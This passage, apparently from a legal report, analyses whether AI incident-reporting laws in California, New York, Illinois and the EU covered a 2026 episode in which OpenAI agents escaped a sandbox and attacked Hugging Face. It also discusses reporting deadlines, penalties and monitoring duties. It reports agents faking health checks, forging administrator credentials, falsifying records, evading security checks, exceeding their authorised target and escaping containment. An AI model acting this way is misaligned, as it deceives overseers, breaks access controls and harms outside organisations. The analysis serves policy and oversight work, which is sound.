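The agents' dealings with OpenAI's security systems are better evidence of deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including how to fake health checks run by OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also describes agents that forged administrator credentials for one of its internal services. A forged credential is a false signal that an agent produces because it will make an access control let the agent through. That meets a functional test of deception, which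 does not depend on what the agent believed or intended. The statute has no exception for deception that is also hacking, though OpenAI could reasonably object that nearly every intrusion involves some false credential, so this reading would turn the deception category into a category for hacking.

If this reading is right, the break-in at Hugging Face matters only as evidence of risk, because the category covers deception "against the frontier developer". One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it routine diagnostics. This was plainly deceptive, but the category does not cover it because the agent deceived Hugging Face, not the developer. The agents' conduct inside OpenAI's own network is closer to what the legislature described, though it has drawn much less public attention than the break-in.

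Both reports found little sign that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. This is of limited help to OpenAI, because the statute refers to the developer's "controls or monitoring", and most of those are software. The investigators also found that no agent alerted a human, and that only three to six considered doing so. Failing to alert anyone is not a deceptive technique, though it is worrying for anyone who hopes that agents will report on each other.

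### The exception for evaluations

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* misreads the law when it states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to test whether models can exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. The instructions restricted agents to that flaw. An agent that faked its record broke the rules of the test, which was not designed to elicit deception.

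KQED also wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, wrongly described SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. The exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, so if an agent escaped from an evaluation and injured someone, the developer would have to report it.

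Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met, for much the same reason as above. The best counterargument is that the agents aimed their faked records at the scorer, which is part of the evaluation. But the exception depends on what the evaluation was designed to do, and OpenAI can hardly have designed it to test whether agents would deceive a check that OpenAI had not built. The counterargument also does not cover the forged credentials, which had nothing to do with scoring.

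### Whether the deception demonstrated a greater risk

Arnold and Llerena think materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in AI models make the models' actions potentially more consequential, and that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

OpenAI's own report is evidence on the other side. In it, OpenAI calls the abilities that the agents showed "a critical shift in the security landscape" and describes the event as the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the event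 "a major warning shot". A developer that had assumed in its risk assessment that separate agents would not work together would have good reason to revise that assessment.

OpenAI also reports that, in later experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The risk to the public from those products may therefore have changed little. But catastrophic risk under SB 53 also includes risk from developing a model and using it internally, and in this case OpenAI was running its models without those protections.

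A further difficulty is that the model must have used deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so it is not enough that the episode as a whole was alarming. Most of the alarming evidence concerns the agents' hacking skill and their cooperation. The faked records were experiments and are weak evidence of that risk. The forged credentials are stronger evidence, because they gave agents administrator access to a system that was supposed to contain them.

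The evidence published in August supports a respectable case that OpenAI had to report, and that case is stronger than anyone outside the company could have known in July. But a careful lawyer could also have advised OpenAI in good faith that it did not have to. Arnold and Llerena object that this makes the law circular, because a report is meant to give officials information that, under the deception category, a company may need before it knows whether to report. The Hugging Face case supports their objection, since outside investigators needed unusual access to OpenAI's records and about $400,000 worth of computing credits to establish what the agents had concealed and from whom.

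### What the state concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The article does not give his reasons. He spoke sixteen days before the two detailed reports appeared, so he may not have known about the faked records. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the deception category.

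Snow's remark doesn't bind a court, and the Attorney General, not the Office of Emergency Services, enforces the statute. But the remark would make a penalty harder to obtain. If the agency that receives the reports said publicly that none was due, OpenAI could argue that it had no fair notice of a duty to file one.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot use them to check. Arnold and Llerena note that even if OpenAI had filed a report, state law would have required little more than the date and a short summary.

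### The same event under SB 1047

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because the bill had several grounds for requiring a report. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, but his claim is plausible because the final text did not require anyone to be hurt or deceived for an incident to be reportable.

The behaviour clause would have applied to a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Agents that work for days without supervision act autonomously, on the more natural reading of the word. What the user requested is hard to determine when an agent deletes backups to save money, but it is unusually clear here. OpenAI's researchers were the users, and their instructions limited each agent to one target and one flaw. The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them understood this.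 One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Human agents have authority to do what they reasonably understand their principal to want, so under that rule the sentence would be close to an admission that the agent was acting without authority.

Agents gave each other assignments on the message board, and a coordinating agent that called itself PHASEONE sent hundreds of them. If another agent counts as a user, some of the attackers were acting on request. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would let a group of agents authorise its own misconduct.

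The event also fits SB 1047's clause on the critical failure of a model's controls, since the sandbox failed to contain the agents. Both clauses required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a very damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure. For about two days, unsupervised agents had administrator access to parts of a platform on which many software developers depend, which did raise the risk of something worse. But Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is, and much of the concern afterwards was about what the event revealed rather than the harm it caused. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have fitted better, because it required only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. OpenAI would probably have had to report under either text, with less room for argument under New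 York's.

### The same event in Europe

None of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act clearly occurred. Nobody was injured, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but there is no sign that it permanently lost the use of them. Whether the clause on fundamental rights applies depends on what the agents read. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. OpenAI reported that agents also got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Staff messages usually contain personal data, but the European Commission reads the clause narrowly, and an infringement on that scale would probably be too small to count.

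The Code of Practice is clearer. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, and the takeover of another company's production systems is hard to describe as anything else. OpenAI has signed the Code's safety chapter and, according to Euractiv, reported this breach in Europe. A Californian official considered the same event below the threshold. The difference comes from a voluntary code rather than from the statute.

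OpenAI might have argued that the Act did not apply, because it excludes research and testing before a model is on the market. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, according to Wijk and colleagues. But the other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report shows that one of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face production machine and another copied part of a private dataset to a public page. A regulator could have treated these actions alone as a reportable breach. The American state laws also cover unreleased models, so the same argument would not arise under them.

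### Other companies' agents

Similar events have happened at other companies. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems. Google has disclosed that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

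Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents, or the episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The article does not apply the definition to each incident, and the result could depend on facts that only the developer has. No category applies if an agent entered a stranger's server without trying to mislead its developer, but the deception category might apply if the agent also falsified its logs.

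Many lesser cases are easier to classify. Arnold and Llerena mention a model that METR had asked to update a web application. The model presented a picture of a fake version instead of doing the work. This was clearly deception, but it reveals very little about catastrophic risk, so a developer would not have to report similar conduct by its own agents. KQED describes a test from April in which a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed environment and report back. The model did so, and then went beyond the request by working out a route to the open internet. The exception in SB 53 did not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception and this one was designed to elicit an escape. The escape was still not reportable, because it injured nobody and apparently deceived nobody.

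In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. Meta and Google have since disclosed incidents. Nearly everything the public knows about such cases comes from companies that chose to disclose them or from outsiders who noticed the effects, so no one can estimate how common they are.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

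Officials had to ask OpenAI for information it had not published. Fifteen states joined a coalition to demand transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Mission Local reports that members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor the testing of its models, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has tested the allegations. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta is asking for an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents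 as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which would matter far less to a company of OpenAI's size than the injunction.

The complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by the time of the lawsuit, but had told investigators of more than 80. Accounts differ on whether the larger number includes the Hugging Face hack. Grande (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, refers to the hack and at least 80 other incidents, while Bonta called it "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that the figure includes cases in which agents merely reached the internet during a test, so it does not mean 80 successful attacks.

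Even if the figures are right, the gap between 27 and 80 does not show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the statute requires reports to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. A company that lost control of its agents 80 times and published 27 of the cases could report none to the state and still comply, provided that nobody was hurt and none of the cases met the conditions for deception.

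CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK both give public nuisance and unfair competition as the legal bases of the suit, and neither mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws. To use SB 53 this way, Bonta would have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident, even though an official from another part of the state government had said it fell below the threshold. A claim based on careless testing would not require that proof.

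The public nuisance claim also faces difficulties, because under California law a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the agents broke into one company. Bonta will probably have to rely on the continuing danger from OpenAI's testing. The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

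Bonta also alleges that before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI conceded part of this in its August report, acknowledging that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety, which will be much harder to prove than the missed signals.

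OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that point, but other companies' failures are not a defence to a claim that OpenAI's own testing was unsafe.

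## Reasonable belief, discovery and awareness: when the clock starts

OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026, but the company did not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. A 72-hour deadline running from the first escape would have passed on 11 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by tying the deadline to what the developer knows, but they have chosen different standards of knowledge, which can move a deadline by weeks.

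| Law | What starts the clock | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Learning of the incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | None |
| SB 53, California | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | A determination that the incident occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The same 24-hour rule |
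| SB 315, Illinois | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The same 24-hour rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days, or immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | None |
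| Code of Practice | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer "discovers" the danger, so in New York and Illinois the most urgent report may require more knowledge than the ordinary one. The event must also already be a critical safety incident, so a theft of weights that has hurt nobody does not start the 24 hours, even if the thieves threaten to attack a hospital the next day. The 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the developer must still report to the state's AI office within 72 hours.

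### What reasonable belief requires

The final text of SB 1047 gave the developer 72 hours to report an incident after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). New York and Illinois now use the same phrase.

To apply this test, a court would first ask which facts the developer had learned, and then whether a reasonable developer with those facts would have believed that an incident had occurred. Lawyers call the test objective because the second question does not depend on what the staff actually believed. If a safety manager reads that an agent ignored a stop command and injured someone, the clock starts even if she sincerely does not believe it. A colleague's bad feeling, without evidence, is not enough to start it. The test covers only facts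 the developer has learned, so it does not by itself require anyone to look for more.

Suspicion is a lower standard than reasonable belief. An engineer who sees an unexplained gap in an agent's logs has reason to suspect interference, but a crashed disk would explain the gap just as well. She comes closer to a reasonable belief if she finds that the gap began one second after the agent opened the logging settings.

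Probable cause, the standard that American police must meet to arrest someone, is harder to distinguish from reasonable belief. In *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court described it as facts that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that someone had committed an offence, which is nearly the same test. The Court has also said that probable cause does not require the offence to be more likely than not. But a court need not apply the same threshold to a reporting law, which determines when a company must report rather than what the state may do to a person. None of the AI laws gives a percentage, so a developer in Illinois with evidence of a 40 per cent chance that an agent overrode a safety control cannot be sure whether it already has a reasonable belief.

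A developer does not need to be certain before it reports. All three states let a developer amend its report when it discovers more, so their legislatures evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete.

### Discovery and determination

California's rule, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The 15 days could start when the developer finds out what its model did, even if its lawyers are still debating whether that was a critical safety incident. Or they could start only when the developer concludes that it was, in which case a company could postpone the deadline by not asking its lawyers to decide.

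The drafting history suggests that "discovering" requires more than a reasonable belief. Wiener used the reasonable-belief standard in SB 1047 and left it out of SB 53. But SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer has violated it. A court could infer that the Legislature deliberately set a different standard for developers.

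The more natural reading of "discovering" is that the developer has actually found out what happened, but there are also arguments for starting the clock earlier. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and California has an established discovery rule for lawsuits. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing over an injury starts once the injured person suspects, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused it. Applied to AI incidents, that rule would start the clock on less than a reasonable belief. But time limits for lawsuits exist to keep old claims out of court, which is a poor reason to make a safety report due on suspicion alone.

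In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". Read literally, this wording would put a developer in breach if it took 16 days to notice the incident. A court would follow the enacted text, which avoids that result.

New York's wording raises a different problem because it sets two deadlines. Under *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the developer must report within 72 hours "from a determination" that an incident has occurred or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that learns the facts on Monday and makes its determination on Friday could argue that it may choose the later deadline. That reading would make the reasonable-belief clause almost redundant, because companies rarely determine that an incident happened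 before they have reason to believe it did. A court would more likely apply whichever deadline came first.

It is easy to overlook that New York's deadline has two alternative triggers. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), published some three months before Hochul signed the final amendments, mentioned only the determination. A company that relied on that description might think it could take as long as it liked to make the determination. Illinois left out the determination trigger, so a company could not make that argument there.

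### How older laws define the moment

Of the two closest comparisons, European data-protection law has the more settled interpretation of awareness. A controller has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming "aware" of it. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, define this as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly after a first alert and does not count as aware during that time. For example, a clinic is aware at once if a patient returns another patient's records that it sent her by mistake, but it may check first if its network slows down for no obvious reason.

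The Board expects a controller to have measures that can detect a breach and to investigate promptly, so a slow inquiry does not postpone awareness indefinitely. This limits the advantage companies get from "reasonable degree of certainty", which sounds like a higher threshold than reasonable belief.

The comparable American law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that a covered company must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The payment deadline does not depend on belief, since a company knows when it has paid.

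CIRCIA's reporting duty is not yet in force, so the available guidance on its standard is provisional. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA, the responsible agency, sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and that the review was still under way on 11 November. When CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, it expected technical specialists, not senior executives, to do the preliminary analysis needed for a reasonable belief, and it expected the analysis to take hours rather than days.

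Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a water utility whose control system starts communicating with the outside world. Nobody yet knows whether the cause is a badly configured device, a curious researcher or an attack. The article argues that the company must investigate enough to give its belief a factual basis, but does not need a confirmed conclusion. An AI developer could sensibly take the same approach, although no court in California, New York or Illinois has to adopt it.

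### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the definition

A reasonable belief is easier to recognise when the reportable event is simple, such as a ransom payment. A developer with a possible critical safety incident has to judge both what its model did and whether that conduct fits a definition with disputed terms.

In the earlier example of the falsified log, an engineer finds that an agent's log entry does not match a separate record on the server. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent rewrote the entry and the logging software did not simply fail. The company's lawyer thinks that if the agent did rewrite it, the episode has a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk and plainly meets the other conditions. The chance that the event is reportable is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. On their combined estimates the event is probably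 not reportable, even though neither thinks it unlikely to qualify on the question they were asked.

More investigation reduces only part of this doubt. If the engineer repeats the job many times and becomes 99 per cent sure that the agent rewrote the entry, the combined figure rises to just under 50 per cent. Further tests will leave it there, because the remaining doubt is about what "materially" means. A developer that waits to resolve the question by testing may wait well past its deadline.

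New York and Illinois require a reasonable belief that "a critical safety incident has occurred", which appears to cover both what happened and whether it legally counts as an incident. A court might still treat the second part as a question of law, on which an honest mistake is ordinarily no excuse. A developer that knew exactly what its agent had done would then have reported late if its lawyers had decided the event was not an incident and the court disagreed. The developer would have a strong objection that it lacked fair notice, at least until an agency or a court had explained the disputed term.

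### Whose knowledge counts

The AI laws do not specify which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what an employee knows if the information matters to that employee's job. The clock therefore starts when an engineer who monitors agents understands what the logs show, even if she tells nobody until after the weekend. It probably does not start when a salesman hears a rumour about the incident.

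The relevant facts may also be spread among several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who used several cheques at once. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to go so far, particularly where a crime requires intent. Under this rule, if one employee of an AI developer knew that an agent had ignored a command and another knew that a customer had been injured, the company would be treated as knowing both facts, even if neither employee had reason to suspect an incident.

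An automated monitor is not an employee or, in law, an agent. The New York and Illinois laws refer to a developer "learning" facts, and California's to "discovering" an incident. A developer has probably not learned or discovered anything from an alert that nobody has read, so the clock would not start. A court that found this too lenient might borrow from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for commercial dealings. Under the Code, an organisation has notice of information from the time it would have reached the right person had the organisation exercised due diligence. On that approach, a serious alert left unread for a week would start the clock, but one of ten thousand trivial alerts would not.

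A company may be treated as aware of an incident before its contractor reports it. In December 2018 an outside researcher told a contractor for Twitter's American parent company about a fault that had exposed users' private posts. The parent identified a possible data breach on 3 January 2019, but its staff missed a step in their procedure, and Twitter's Irish subsidiary, the data controller, did not hear of it until 7 January. The subsidiary notified the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000. The procedural lapse did not excuse the delay, so a developer that hires another company to monitor its AI agents could expect similar treatment in Europe.

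Under the American laws, a customer's complaint matters once the developer's staff receive it, and even then it may need checking. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the clock may start when "the deployer" becomes aware, so the provider could lose some of its reporting time if a hospital or bank using the system learns of the incident first. The words "where applicable" leave it unclear when the deployer's awareness counts.

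Whose knowledge counts as the company's matters when an employee reports an incident internally. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, and to share what employees submit with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, an employee could describe an incident in full and the company might not legally know of it for three months. A court would therefore have good reason to count the knowledge of whoever handles the complaint.

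### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a logistics company in the EU uses a frontier developer's agent to run the loading machines in a warehouse. For comparison, assume that all the laws are in force and apply to the developer, and that the event qualifies under each. The incident begins on Monday 1 March 2027. The last column shows when a 72-hour period would end if it started at that point.

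| Time | What happens | End of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The agent ignores a stop command, and a machine breaks a worker's leg | Thursday, 09:00 |
| Monday, 09:20 | The developer's monitor raises an alert that nobody reads | Thursday, 09:20 |
| Monday, 15:00 | The customer emails the developer that the machine kept moving and a worker is in hospital | Thursday, 15:00 |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | A support employee reads the email and forwards it | Friday, 10:00 |
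| Tuesday, 16:00 | An engineer sees in the logs that the agent received the stop command and carried on | Friday, 16:00 |
| Thursday, 12:00 | Tests rule out a fault in the customer's equipment | Sunday, 12:00 |
| Friday, 17:00 | The company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident | Monday 8 March, 17:00 |

Under SB 1047 and the Illinois law, the best starting point for the clock is Tuesday at 16:00. By then the engineer knows about the command, the agent's response and the injury, and a reasonable developer would believe it had lost control of the agent. The report is due on Friday at 16:00, an hour before the lawyers reach their conclusion. The customer's email about a machine that would not stop gives some support for starting on Tuesday morning, but a single complaint does not establish that the agent was at fault.

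New York's deadline is also Friday at 16:00 if the earlier of its two alternatives governs. If the developer may wait for its own determination, the deadline is the following Monday at 17:00. California's 15 days end on 17 March if the developer discovered the incident on Tuesday, or on 20 March if it discovered the incident only when the lawyers classified it. If the engineer also discovered that the agent was still running machines elsewhere and might injure someone at any moment, all three states would require the developer to warn a suitable authority by Wednesday at 16:00.

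The broken leg and the hospital stay count as serious harm to health in the European Commission's draft guidance. Under the Code of Practice, the developer has until 17 March to report if it became aware of its model's involvement on Tuesday. Article 73 would apply to the provider of the warehouse system, which may be a different company. The provider's deadline is 16 March if it runs from when the customer became aware on Monday, though the provider must report sooner if it establishes the cause sooner. Article 55(1)(c) alone sets no deadline, so a developer that has not signed the Code has to judge what "undue delay" means.

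If the worker died on Wednesday, the Code's deadline would be earlier, on 12 March, because the limit for a death is 10 days. The American deadlines would not change, because the state laws set no separate deadline for deaths.

### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

The gaps in the invented case are short compared with those in a real case involving Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The access took place on 18 June 2026. The developer learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

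At least 44 of those days passed before the developer knew. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer knows could not have shortened that period, which depends on how well the developer monitors its models. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the government heard. Under a 72-hour rule, the notice would have been late whichever day in August the developer discovered the access, but under California's 15-day rule it would have been late only if the developer had discovered the access before 26 August.

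These calculations do not show that anyone broke a reporting law. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and California would not have required a report of access that injured nobody unless the access met the conditions for deception. A court would also need a more exact date than the month, because "learned of in August" could refer to the day an engineer saw an odd log entry or the day the company confirmed what had happened, and those days may be weeks apart.

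### Penalties, confidentiality and admissions

California's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation. In New York, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly set the same maximums as New York. All three states base the amount on the severity of the violation. They penalise only large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and so take in $1 million in less than a day.

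The EU can impose much larger fines. The Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently infringes its duties. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The requirement of intent or negligence gives some protection to a developer that investigated promptly and made a reasonable mistake.

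Reports to all three states are exempt from public-records requests, which reduces the risk of bad publicity, but officials can still pass them on. In California they may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. New York's office may forward reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Forwarded reports remain exempt from disclosure under New York's law, while California's text does not address this separately. In Illinois every report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a penalty. A cautious developer may be less comfortable reporting there, even though the public sees no more than in the other states.

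None of the three laws makes a report an admission of liability, but they also lack the European template's statement that it is not one. The laws require the report to explain why the incident qualifies, so a developer with only a reasonable belief has to argue that its own model met the definition. It can partly protect itself by describing the facts and the remaining doubts. But an exemption from public-records requests does not automatically keep a document out of a lawsuit, and American courts generally let a party use its opponent's statements as evidence.

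New York's law only preserves a large developer's right to blame someone or something else for the harm, and does not prevent anyone from quoting the report in court. This is narrower than the provision Berman and Oberfield describe, which they suggest softened this problem by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what others controlled. California and Illinois have no such provision, though nothing in their laws prevents a developer from making the same argument.

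CIRCIA gives companies much stronger protection. Nobody may use a report made under it as evidence in court, and regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely through such a report. A state that wanted earlier AI incident reports could adopt the same rule. The drawback is that a regulator who learned of serious negligence from a report would need to prove it from other sources.

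### The choice to report as a calculation

A developer that is unsure whether an event is reportable has a financial reason to report it if

**p × L > F**

where p is the chance that the event is reportable, L is the expected cost of wrongly staying silent, and F is the cost of reporting. L depends on how likely it is that the authorities will find out, and on what the company will then lose in penalties, legal fees and business. F covers staff time, lawyers and the risk that the report leads to an investigation. The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

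In the falsified log example, p is 0.4. No outsider noticed anything, so we assume a 10 per cent chance of exposure. If exposure would cost the company $5 million, including a $1 million penalty, L is $500,000 and p × L is $200,000. If F is $300,000, the company saves money by staying silent. It would have a financial reason to report only if p exceeded 0.6.

The warehouse injury gives a different result. The facts are clearer, so let p be 0.9. A customer, a hospital and a safety inspector know about the accident, so suppose an 80 per cent chance of exposure at a cost of $10 million. L is then $8 million and p × L is $7.2 million. Even if the chance of an investigation raises F to $1 million, the company should report, and it would still have a reason to if p were only 13 per cent.

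The penalties contribute little to either result. In the case of the log, if the company considered only a $1 million fine, L would be $100,000, and reporting would cost three times that even if the company were certain that the event was reportable. If all three states imposed their maximum for a first violation, the expected fine would only equal the cost of reporting. With the European maximum of €300 million and the same 10 per cent chance of exposure, L would be €30 million. A chance of about 1 per cent that the event was reportable would then justify a report, although regulators seldom impose the maximum.

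The formula describes only a company's incentive. Once the duty exists, a large developer that fails to report because it finds reporting too expensive still breaks the law. The formula also leaves out the benefit to others, such as a second developer that might fix the same fault if the authorities warned it. That benefit may be much larger than F, but the reporting company doesn't receive it.

Higher fines would raise L, and so would a greater chance of exposure. The whistleblower provisions increase that chance, because an engineer who disagrees with a decision not to report can go to the Attorney General with legal protection. From 2028, Illinois law directs independent auditors to check large developers' compliance with its section on safety frameworks, not the separate section on incident reports. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety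 incidents, so an auditor who tests those procedures may find an unreported incident.

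## Monitoring models that others deploy

As the Medicare case illustrates, no deadline in the American state laws can start while the developer knows nothing about the incident. A company that watches its models closely will therefore have more incidents to report than one that doesn't. The problem is greatest when customers and strangers run the model, since much of what it does then happens on computers the developer cannot inspect.

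### The incentive not to look

Whether a company gains financially from finding an incident depends on the loss it avoids by doing so (D), the cost of detection (m) and the cost of reporting (F). Monitoring pays if

**D > m + F**

Suppose a company would spend $200,000 to detect an incident and $300,000 to report it. If an agent is running out of control in the company's own network, finding it early might avoid $2 million in damage, which would leave the company $1.5 million better off. If someone else's copy of the model harms a person who will never learn which model was responsible, the company doesn't count the victim's loss, so detecting and reporting the incident might save it only $50,000 and leave it $450,000 worse off.

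Other areas of law weaken this incentive. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. If courts applied this rule to incident reports, it would cover a manager who told staff not to open customers' complaints about agents, but probably not a company that had simply never built a monitoring system.

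Company directors have a separate reason to set up such a system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety. An AI developer's shareholders, rather than the state, could bring a similar claim against its directors.

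A legislature could also attribute knowledge to the developer. Under federal rules on consumer products, a manufacturer counts as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. None of the three state AI laws has an equivalent rule.

### Whether each law requires monitoring

| Law | What the developer must do to find incidents |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No express duty to monitor for incidents, but a yearly review of safeguards and reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable |
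| SB 53, California | No general duty; large developers must follow their own published procedures for identifying incidents |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Much the same as California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers must collect and analyse data on performance (Article 72), and deployers must monitor use and inform providers (Article 26) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of" serious incidents, by a method they choose |
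| Code of Practice | Signatories must monitor models after release and search outside sources for incidents |

SB 1047 would have given developers an indirect reason to monitor their models, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the "quality and rigor" of its investigation of risks, according to the text in AGORA. SB 53 has no such provision. A large developer can face a penalty if it promises in its safety framework to scan its agents' activity and then doesn't. But the framework can be vague, and small frontier developers don't need one. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, but a company can complete that assessment without checking what its agents have done.

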